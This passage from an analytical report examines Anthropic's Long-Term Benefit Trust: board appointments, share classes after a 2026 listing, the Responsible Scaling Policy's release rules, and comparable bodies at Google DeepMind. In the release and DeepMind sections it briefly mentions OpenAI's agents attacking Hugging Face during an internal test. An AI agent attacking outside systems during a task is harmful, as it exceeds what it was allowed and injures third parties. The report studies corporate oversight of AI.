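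Trustees hold no Anthropic shares, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when announcing a new trustee in July. They are less fully independent of management, since the company chose the first trustees and is consulted on every later appointment, though it has no vote.

Anthropic did not think being a public benefit corporation was enough, because directors would still answer only to the shareholders who elect and remove them. The Trust changes who elects the directors. As an example of when this might matter, Anthropic gave a choice between testing a future model carefully for catastrophic risks and being first to market. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business, where it thought safety and commercial success usually went together.

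This reasoning assumes that directors care whether the trustees keep them on. Some probably do, but the Trust's choices include Reed Hastings, the billionaire co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Losing a seat at Anthropic would not hurt either of them much. With directors like these, the Trust's influence comes mostly from choosing them and only slightly from being able to remove them.

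### A slow start

The trustees have been slow to appoint directors and have often left their own seats empty. The table lists the main changes to the Trust and to the board seats it fills.

| Date | Trustees | Directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson become the first five | |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves for a US government post | |
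| May 2024 | | Jay Kreps joins |
| May 2025 | | Reed Hastings joins |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins | |
| February 2026 | | Chris Liddell joins |
| April 2026 | | Vas Narasimhan joins |
| May 2026 | | Kreps resigns |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves for a job at Anthropic | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | |

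After Matheny left, the trustees took about 18 months to add anyone new. For most of that time, two of the five seats were empty. Bahl and Robinson have since left too, so Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only original trustee still serving. One seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026.

The Trust gained its power to appoint directors in stages. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that uses a language model to check its entries, dates the last stage to November 2024. If that is right, the trustees took another 17 months to use the power fully. Directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, when the Trust appointed Narasimhan. By then the board had seven seats, and the Trust could fill four of them.

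That majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors.

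Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied board vote as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in it. For more than four months, he could therefore have decided a vote that split the Trust's directors from the rest of the board. Nothing suggests that the board ever split that way. The trustees had let their majority lapse during a summer when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, though they could have restored it by filling one seat.

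There are some innocent explanations for the Trust's slowness in filling seats. It needs people who understand AI, have no stake in Anthropic and do not work for a competitor or a large customer. Kreps's departure suggests that a technology executive can quickly stop meeting such conditions as Anthropic expands into new markets. Still, the Trust should be good at filling seats, since that is its only strong power.

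Outsiders have also had difficulty telling which directors the Trust chose. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell, a former White House official, did not say who had appointed him, and loops credits the Trust with the appointment only because no other seat was available.

### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar's departure is harder to explain away because he left the Trust for a job at Anthropic. The former California Supreme Court justice became the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The bar on owning shares protects trustees' judgment while they serve, but it doesn't stop them from taking a well-paid job at Anthropic afterwards. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid annoying the executives who might offer it, even if no one mentions the possibility.

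There is no sign that Cuéllar's plans affected anything he did as a trustee, and Anthropic may have wanted someone who already knew the company well. But either the Trust has no rule requiring a gap between the two roles, or its rule allowed this move. A waiting period of a year or two would be a small burden on Anthropic.

His exit also left three trustees in office until Stubbs arrived in October, and one of them, Bernanke, had joined only in July. During those weeks, Anthropic amended its charter and, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, asked its shareholders to give the founders voting control. This was probably the most important change to the company's governance since 2023, and it came while the Trust, which is meant to oversee that governance, was two members short.

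Critics also object to the trustees' backgrounds. Of the four current trustees, Shah comes from global health, Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve and Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four has a background comparable to that of Christiano, one of the first trustees, who had founded a research organisation to study dangerous models.

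Trustees don't evaluate models themselves, and a former central banker may be better than a machine learning researcher at judging whether a prospective director can say no to a chief executive. But trustees also advise Anthropic on the risks of AI, and they need to know when a director is getting a safety question wrong. Having one AI specialist among the five trustees would help with both, and the Trust could appoint one to its empty seat.

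### Votes after the share offering

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and an accompanying private sale. Thousands of new shareholders would normally weaken a company's founders. Anthropic avoided this by dividing its stock into five classes, described in the prospectus it filed in October (*Form S-1*, 2026).

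| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote a share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
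| T | The Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

The general matters include elections for the seats that the Trust does not fill. The Trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders choose the other three, so together they choose the whole board. According to the prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The founders' votes also cover the board seat that Anthropic had reserved for investors in 2023, so investors with large stakes can no longer elect a director without the founders' help.

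The founders who hold this power are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. An eighth, Ben Mann, is not in the group, though Anthropic told Dina that it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026). If a majority of the group cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, so a deadlock among the founders would leave the decision to everyone else.

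These seven people are insulated from other shareholders, but their wealth still depends on the share price. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing control because the Class F share carries its votes separately. The donations should reduce the conflict between their wealth and their judgment over time. Even then, each would have about $4 billion in Anthropic shares, while trustees may not own any.

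The founders' control ends once the group has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, since no other holder will have a comparable block of votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board will also divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, a structure that companies once used to resist hostile takeovers. It could also slow down the trustees in replacing several directors, unless they kept the right to remove directors mid-term.

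Because a single holder, the Trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its top executives, on the committee that deals with board nominations.

### The employees' share

Class E stock is the newest part of the structure. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic issues it to employees, who lose it if they leave for a rival. The cover of the prospectus limits its votes to "certain limited matters" but does not list them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) refers to "specified protections".

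Mowshowitz goes further and interprets the arrangement as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This power would be limited, because the prospectus describes the employees' vote as narrow. But if it covers even some of the Trust's decisions about directors, the trustees do not always have final say over those decisions, which are their sole function.

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees overturned their board's decision by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, giving employees a vote could settle some disputes without wrecking the company, and the trustees would know in advance whose support they needed. A founder who wanted to override the Trust would then have to convince the staff first, some of whom joined because they worry about the dangers of AI.

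But employees are not neutral between the Trust and the founders. Several of the founders manage them, and most employees own stock or hope to. They might also have to vote without knowing things that the trustees know but cannot share. In a conflict over a very profitable model, they would have much the same financial reasons to side with management as OpenAI's employees did.

Amazon and Google can put pressure on Anthropic even without general votes, because they supply it with computing power and money on terms that depend partly on its growth. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, though Anthropic has blacked out the amounts of those targets. Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the offering, and Zinner reports that $10 billion remained available under its financing agreement afterwards. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but it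 had more influence than anyone who did. A trustee or director considering a delay would have to ask which payments it might put at risk.

### Who can amend or end the Trust

The 2023 documents provided three ways to make an important change to the Trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on it. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Ending that option made sense because the trustees would otherwise have been negotiating with directors they had chosen. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

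Morley and colleagues call this shareholder override a safeguard for investors. Anthropic defended it mainly as a precaution, because it was trying something new, doubted it would get the details right the first time, and did not want to be stuck with a serious mistake. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The supermajority required for an override was to rise as the Trust gained power.

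Anthropic's announcement did not say how large the supermajority had to be. One Longterm Wiki summary of an earlier charter puts the threshold at 75% of the voting power until November 2025, but only under certain conditions. Another puts it at 85% from then on. Both summaries are machine-written, so their figures are better treated as leads than as settled facts. If the 85% figure is right, holders of a little over 15% of the votes could have blocked any attempt to overrule the trustees.

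In September 2026 Anthropic amended the charter, and loops found no provision in the new version that lets shareholders override the Trust. Class T stock can become ordinary common stock only if the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders both agree. Delaware law also requires a company's board to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. The founders' 50.1% is therefore not enough to strip the Class T share of its powers.

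The charter protects the share but not necessarily the trustees who vote it. The trust agreement sets the rules for choosing trustees. If shareholders can rewrite that agreement on their own, they could change those rules, bring in friendlier trustees, and get from them any consent the charter requires. loops presumes that the agreement lets shareholders do this, because Anthropic had described such an override in 2023 and it was no longer in the charter.

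The Trust's terms were still undisclosed on 22 October 2026, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Four days later Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits, including, according to Rijo's list, "the trust and founder agreements". The public can now read the current charter and the trust agreement, which had been secret for three years.

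The September charter mentioned a voting agreement and implied that the Trust was a party to it, and loops worried that it might oblige the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. Rijo's list includes an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement but no voting agreement, possibly because private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company lists its shares. Even an expired agreement could help explain how the Trust chose the current directors.

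The prospectus also provides for a future without the Trust. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that if Class T stock passed to someone with no obligation to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions. This protection is limited because those provisions let directors balance the mission against profit, and the new holder would choose most of the directors.

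The offering has probably changed who could use a shareholder override. If an 85% threshold still applies and the founders' Class F votes count towards it, other shareholders, with at most 49.9% of the votes, could not overrule the trustees without the founders. The founders start with 50.1% and would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which would come from their own Class A shares. If the Class F votes do not count, outside investors would have much more influence over an override. In both cases, the founders' position is at least as strong as before the offering.

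### The claim that the Trust is powerless

Critics have argued for years that the Trust might be powerless, citing both the override and Anthropic's secrecy. Anthropic often cited the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety before profit, but it had not published the trust agreement or shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The critics also pointed out that the company and its larger long-term shareholders could enforce the agreement, but that nobody represented the public. They asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let an outsider read it in confidence and report any serious problems.

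Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, raised a related worry about the coming share sale in June, drawing on a Harvard Law paper about bodies that guard a company's mission. If shareholders could dissolve the Trust, selling shares to the public would let fund managers decide whether it survives.

The founders' voting control answers much of Gioino's concern. Wall Street now has a minority of the general votes, and the seven founders have the majority. KSL quotes Anthropic's description of them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They created the Trust, so they have had little reason so far to destroy it, and they can protect it from impatient investors.

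But the Trust was also meant to check the people who run the company, and two of the seven founders are its chief executive and its president. If they disagreed with the trustees about a dangerous model, the founders' votes would make it harder for the trustees to restrain them. Anthropic has made the Trust safer from investors, but its own leaders now share control of three board seats for as long as the founders' special share lasts. They may also be able to bypass the trustees with the employees' help.

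Calling the Trust "powerless" now seems too strong. It has chosen directors for four of the seven seats, and there is no public record of shareholders overruling it or trying to. The charter no longer contains the override, and the filing of the trust agreement meets the critics' main request. OpenAI, by contrast, has not published the contract that defines its safety committee's approval right.

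These changes show that the Trust has legal powers, but they are much weaker evidence that it would use them against the founders' wishes. There is no publicly known case in which the trustees chose a director the founders opposed or removed one the founders wanted to keep. The trustees and founders may agree about most things, which would be unsurprising given how Anthropic selected the first trustees. The trustees may also be avoiding appointments that would cause a fight.

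The critics also asked Anthropic to promptly announce any major change to the Trust. As a listed company, Anthropic generally has to report a charter amendment within four business days, but loops notes that the Trust itself has no duty to make public filings. The trustees could cover most of what the securities rules leave out by promising to announce every amendment to their agreement and every vacancy that lasts more than a month or two.

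## What Anthropic's trustees could do about a particular release

The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors cannot order the company to hold back a model. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 leaves that decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves individual deployments, checks major contracts against the policy, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear.

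The board has no routine vote on releases either, but its directors can instruct the company's executives on any part of the business. The Trust lacks that general authority, so it has to rely on a few specific rights and on the directors it has chosen.

### The Trust's place in the policy

Anthropic has rewritten the Trust's role several times since 2023. The July 2026 version keeps the rights in the last row of this table.

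| Version | What Anthropic tells the Trust | What the Trust can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Results of safety evaluations, "promptly"; a quarterly report on how well the company is carrying out the policy | Comment on changes to the policy before the board approves them |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The executives' decision to deploy a model, with the reports behind it, "before moving forward" | Comment on policy changes |
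| 3.0, February 2026 | Each Risk Report and the executives' decisions, after they approve the report | Comment on policy changes and on the choice of outside reviewers; approve or reject a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The same, plus regular briefings on training, test results, safeguards and risks | The same, plus request an outside review and approve the reviewers |

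The timing rule matters most for a model that is about to ship, and it has become weaker. In 2025, Anthropic's executives had to tell the board and the Trust about a decision to deploy before they acted on it. This was limited protection, since the rule set no waiting period and an email an hour before launch would have satisfied it. Since the rewrite of February 2026, executives have had to share their decisions only promptly after approving a Risk Report, which need not coincide with any release, so the trustees are no longer guaranteed to hear of a decision before the launch. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, but the trustees have no right to see that analysis first.

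The briefings added in April partly make up for this. They cover training and test results, so the trustees could hear about a dangerous model months before its release. However, Anthropic promises only that the briefings will be regular, whereas its first version required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report to the board and the Trust every quarter and point out any deficiencies.

According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Trust has also had the right since April to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The reviewers must know how to test for dangerous capabilities and have no financial interest in the company. They may publish anything except confidential details. The trustees can also declare that the public version of a report omits too much for an outside researcher to judge the risk. If the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research,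 that declaration alone obliges Anthropic to commission a review.

The Trust comes closest to a veto when a Risk Report rests largely on marginal risk, meaning risk compared with that of rivals' models, because the Trust and the board must then approve the report. This requirement depends on Anthropic's argument, not on how capable the model is, so it is narrower than Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which reads the policy as creating veto points "on big capabilities advances". If the executives argue that a very powerful model is safe in itself, they do not need the Trust's approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares in the release decision, would presumably also decide whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in it.

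Trustees also have fewer fixed rules to appeal to now. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A trustee could have objected to a release by showing that it broke that commitment. Since February, trustees have usually had to argue that the executives misjudged whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which is much harder to prove.

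The old promise was less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its writer's personal view of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But a revision required a board vote and a public notice, so executives could not quietly drop the promise a few days before a launch.

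### Notice, advice and the board's safety committee

Anthropic's charter gives the Trust a right to advance notice of certain key board actions, according to Morley and colleagues. loops gives two examples from the September 2026 charter, the transfer of a majority of the shares and the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The notice is presumably meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors. An ordinary release probably does not count as a transfer, because customers use the model without receiving a copy of it. The right would matter more if Anthropic wanted to give a model to another company.

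Trustees can also give advice, which Anthropic counts among their tasks. Nobody has to follow it, but a chief executive takes a risk by ignoring a warning from the people who choose most of his board.

KSL reports that the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust appointed both, so two of the trustees' appointees should know more than most about an upcoming model. But two directors cannot outvote five, so the committee can only recommend a delay unless the board has delegated the decision to it.

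None of this gives the trustees a right to manage the company. Popular AI reports that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the Trust authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes only the Trust's powers to elect and remove a majority of the directors, which is consistent with that report. The denial prevents trustees from giving executives orders, but directors could still give them at the trustees' urging.

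When Bernanke joined the Trust in July, Anthropic called it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". It is a check only as far as directors are willing to act on the trustees' concerns. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board. The executives therefore decide unless the board steps in.

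### A model due in ten days

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in ten days. The executives have approved it, and the trustees believe it is unsafe.

They can believe this only if somebody has told them about the model, most likely at a briefing. The latest Risk Report could be months old, and it might not cover the model at all, since the reports cover models already on sale and only some of those in internal use. At least 200 employees read the unredacted reports, and one of them might be worried. But the policy doesn't promise employees a way to report concerns to the Trust, only a choice of recipients that includes the Responsible Scaling Officer and another executive, with a director available if the complaint is about the officer. If the next briefing is a week after the launch, the trustees may first learn about the model from news coverage of its release.

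If the briefing comes in time, the trustees could demand an outside review, and Anthropic would have to carry it out. But the company has up to a week to give the reviewers the report and then asks them to comment within 30 days, so their findings could arrive almost four weeks after the launch. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait for them before releasing the model.

The trustees' quickest step would be to call Dario Amodei. He might agree to a delay, especially if they had noticed something his staff had missed, and this is probably how the Trust would most often affect a release. If he refused, the trustees would have to go to the directors. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, but as president she might well support the launch. Hastings is the lead independent director, and on many boards the person in that role can call the independent directors together, so the trustees would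 probably contact him first.

The trustees could not tell a director how to vote, because every director, including those the Trust appointed, has a legal duty to reach an independent judgment. The table shows what happens to a motion to halt the release, assuming that the three directors the founders elect oppose the motion unless stated otherwise.

| Situation | For a halt | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
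| Full board, all four Trust directors agree | 4 | 3 | The board orders a halt |
| Full board, one Trust director disagrees | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| One Trust seat vacant, the other three agree | 3 | 3 | The release goes ahead |
| One Trust seat vacant, one founder-elected director joins them | 4 | 2 | The board orders a halt |

The 3–3 case was the actual situation in the summer of 2026, when the chief executive could break a tie. That rule may no longer apply, because loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before its share offering.

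Whether the rule survived makes no difference to a motion to halt a release, because a tied motion fails anyway and the executives' decision stands. The rule matters when the board's approval is required. If Anthropic's case for the model rested largely on marginal risk, a 3–3 vote would ordinarily leave the Risk Report unapproved, but a chief executive with a casting vote could approve it on the board's behalf. The trustees could still withhold their own approval.

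Suppose the board is full but one of the Trust's directors thinks the model is safe enough, so a vote to stop the release would fail 3–4. Removing that director would only produce a 3–3 tie, so the trustees would also have to appoint a replacement before the launch. The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so it could probably do both by signing a document, without calling a meeting. But the trustees would first have to agree. Four were in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus, so if they decide by majority, two could block the change.

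Finding a successor would be harder. The candidate would need to be free of conflicts of interest, accept a seat during a dispute, and learn enough about the model within days to vote on it responsibly. A new director who voted as the trustees wished without studying the evidence could lose the legal protection that Delaware gives to informed decisions. After more than four months, the trustees had still not filled Kreps's empty seat. They could be much faster if they kept a list of people they had already vetted, but replacing even one director in ten days would be difficult, and replacing two would be close to impossible.

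The founders might respond by asking employees to use their Class E votes, if those votes cover the Trust's choice of directors. Organising thousands of employees takes time, and the model would stay unreleased during the campaign if the board had already ordered a halt. But if the trustees were still looking for their fourth vote, the model would launch before the employees could act.

With four votes, the board could order Amodei to postpone the release. He would then have to comply, resign, or refuse and risk dismissal. If he threatened to leave, it would take only one of the four directors changing their mind to reverse the decision. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can order a halt without first persuading the company's board.

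So the trustees could stop a release in ten days if they learned of the danger almost immediately, had four directors in place and persuaded all four. Otherwise they would probably need weeks, and their best hope would be that Amodei agreed with them.

### Mythos Preview and the changes to the policy

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

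The restriction is good evidence that Anthropic will limit a model it could sell, but much weaker evidence about the Trust. The policy gave the decision to the executives, and no known public record shows whether the trustees asked for the restriction, supported it or heard about it only afterwards. Their directors did not become a majority of the board until 14 April, so they could not have outvoted the other directors before then.

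A harder test came on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, two months after restricting a model of the same class. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Someone had to judge that those safeguards were good enough for a public release. If the trustees had disagreed, they would have struggled to act with Kreps's seat empty. There is no known public record of their view on this release either.

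The policy changes are slightly more informative. Anthropic had to consult the Trust before the February rewrite, which dropped the commitment to pause, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. Their advice is not publicly known. Trust appointees were not yet a majority of the board that approved the rewrite. The trustees may have objected without success, or they may have accepted Anthropic's reasons for the change.

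The Trust gained its briefings and its powers over outside review on 29 April, 15 days after its directors became a majority. This is the best public evidence that the Trust's position has improved in practice. It is consistent with the trustees having asked for more information with their directors' backing, but also with the executives having offered it unprompted. Anthropic's log records the change but not who wanted it.

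The trustees can also address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take Anthropic's progress "on faith". An annual commentary comes too late to stop a launch, but executives might be more careful if they expected the trustees to criticise a release in print. The commentary would also be a sensible place to list the releases the trustees had discussed in advance.

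### Is indirect power enough?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the trustees without a veto. Directors oversee the whole company and can question its staff, so they should understand a model better than trustees who depend on briefings and do not specialise in AI safety.

Directors can also act before a model is finished. A director who has been asking about safety for a year can push for better monitoring during training, or for a launch date that leaves time for more tests. A veto over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and by the time a finished model reaches a committee with a veto, the company has already spent the money to build it and promised it to customers.

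If a small committee could veto every launch, executives would also have a strong reason to influence who sat on it or to narrow its remit. Each approval would make the committee partly responsible for whatever the model did next. Trustees who only choose directors avoid most of these problems, which may help them remain independent if a real emergency arises.

In an emergency, though, this indirect power is slow and depends on every one of the Trust's directors. Suppose each of the four had an 80% chance (an invented number) of siding with the trustees against the chief executive. If they decided independently, all four would do so only about 41% of the time. In reality they would talk to one another, so one respected director could persuade the others either way. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the same is true of the directors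 they pick.

A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that is ineffective in practice. The Trust's design could work, since four committed directors can stop any release. It failed in practice in the summer of 2026, when a seat was empty and stopping a release would have required help from one of the other three directors.

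It is also hard for outsiders to tell indirect power from no power. If executives routinely drop risky plans because they expect the board to object, the Trust is working as intended, but the public record looks the same as it would if the trustees never raised an objection.

Anthropic could fix much of the timing problem without amending its charter. It could restore the 2025 rule and require that the trustees receive the executives' decision and the evidence for it at least two weeks before any major release. Executives might object that a competitor could launch first during the wait, but most of the evidence should exist by the start of that period anyway, and the board could waive the wait for an urgent security fix. The trustees would still have no veto, but they would have time to persuade four directors, provided they had kept all four seats filled.

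## Comparable bodies at Google DeepMind, Meta and Novo Nordisk

Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's Trust is publicly known to have stopped a release against the executives' wishes. Other companies' experience provides some of the missing evidence. DeepMind's founders tried for years to put their laboratory under a partly independent body, but Google refused. Meta has funded an outside board since 2019 and obeys its decisions within narrow limits. In Denmark, the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk forced out seven of the company's 12 directors in 2025, and the decision was not reversed.

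### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. In the year before the sale, the two sides signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google, which drew on a profile in the magazine 1843. The contract barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created.

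On paper, that is more than any body at OpenAI or Anthropic has today. But the ethics board's control would begin only once DeepMind had built AGI, and researchers still disagree about what would count. A body that is supposed to stop dangerous releases needs power over the next model, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Google also never published the board members' names, so outsiders could not judge how independent they were.

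The contract was also hard to enforce. Once the sale closed, Google owned the company on the other side, and a subsidiary does not normally sue its parent. Someone else, such as DeepMind's founders, would have needed a personal right to sue. OpenAI's restructuring agreements are stronger in this respect because two attorneys general can enforce them.

DeepMind's leaders evidently wanted something firmer than the contract. For several years they negotiated with Google over a separate legal structure, with outside directors and more control over research. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to a Verge article copied on The Verge Today, the founders had suggested the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as the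 kind they were trying to build.

Responsibility for reviewing DeepMind's work went instead to a council of mostly Google executives. DeepMind replied publicly that it still had operational autonomy and the support of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Google had a reasonable case for refusing to hand control to outside directors. It was covering DeepMind's large losses and would have faced much of the blame if one of DeepMind's systems had hurt someone, while the directors would have borne neither the losses nor the blame. The refusal does not show that Google would have released anything the directors would have stopped.

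DeepMind's founders may have waited too long. They had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell to Google. By 2021 Google owned the laboratory and paid for its computers. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, included their plan for a trust in the terms on which investors first bought shares.

### Who approves a Google model

Google has several internal bodies that deal with AI risk. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "which approves model releases". An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members makes recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities. The Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments (Google DeepMind, 2025).

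The Launch Review forum's power of approval is formally stronger than the veto that OpenAI's committee probably holds. But Google's forum is part of the company whose models it reviews. Senior management could presumably overrule it, change its members or replace it.

The rules it works under leave much unspecified. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Staff test each new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. If the model has reached one, they write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The release may go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

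The framework does not identify that function. Its one-paragraph governance section refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures but names no committee or executive. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, welcomes its higher security standard but calls the governance section "thin" and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules at least make clear that the chief executive takes part in the decision and can be blamed for it.

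Google DeepMind also lets the reviewers consider what competitors have released. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker protections, the reviewers can conclude that Google's model adds little danger. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework requires no extra approval for this argument.

Google's rules go further than a veto over releases because they also cover some uses inside the company. The governance function must also approve "high-risk internal deployments" of models with abilities that could greatly speed up AI research or let them evade human oversight. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule about internal use addresses the right kind of danger. However, a model that has reached only the threshold for hacking needs approval only for outside release. Google could therefore run a test like OpenAI's without this approval unless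 the model had also reached one of the other thresholds and someone had classed the test as high-risk.

A parent company can easily rearrange a unit it fully controls, as Google did with DeepMind in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stopped running it and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Several engineers told Fortune (2026) they feared the long-standing "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

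Kavukcuoglu told staff in a memo that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that the unit had to move with "absolute intention and velocity". Neither remark is much evidence of how the next review will go. But no trustee or outside director had to consent to the reorganisation, and DeepMind now has only as much autonomy as Pichai and Kavukcuoglu allow.

Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, criticizes such promises more harshly. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes fighting the company's AI deal with the Pentagon while he worked there. He writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, and that it then signed quietly. This is the account of someone who lost the argument, and it concerns a customer contract rather than a release, but it illustrates what happens to an employee's objection when no body outside management has the power to act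 on it.

Employees who disagree can leave, and several prominent ones have. In one week in June, the Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to found a public benefit corporation, which he told The New York Times might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. These departures hurt Google, and some company sources told Axios that low morale was partly why its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late. But people who leave separately, for different employers and different reasons, put less pressure on a company than OpenAI's staff did by acting together in November 2023.

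DeepMind is the closest of the three cases in subject matter, since Google releases models that compete directly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It is also the least informative about how an insulated body behaves, because DeepMind never got one with working power over releases. The Launch Review forum may be stricter than either rival's procedure, but it is not publicly known to have refused a model, and a delay like Gemini 3.5 Pro's is not evidence that it did.

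### Meta's Oversight Board: binding on posts, advisory on policy

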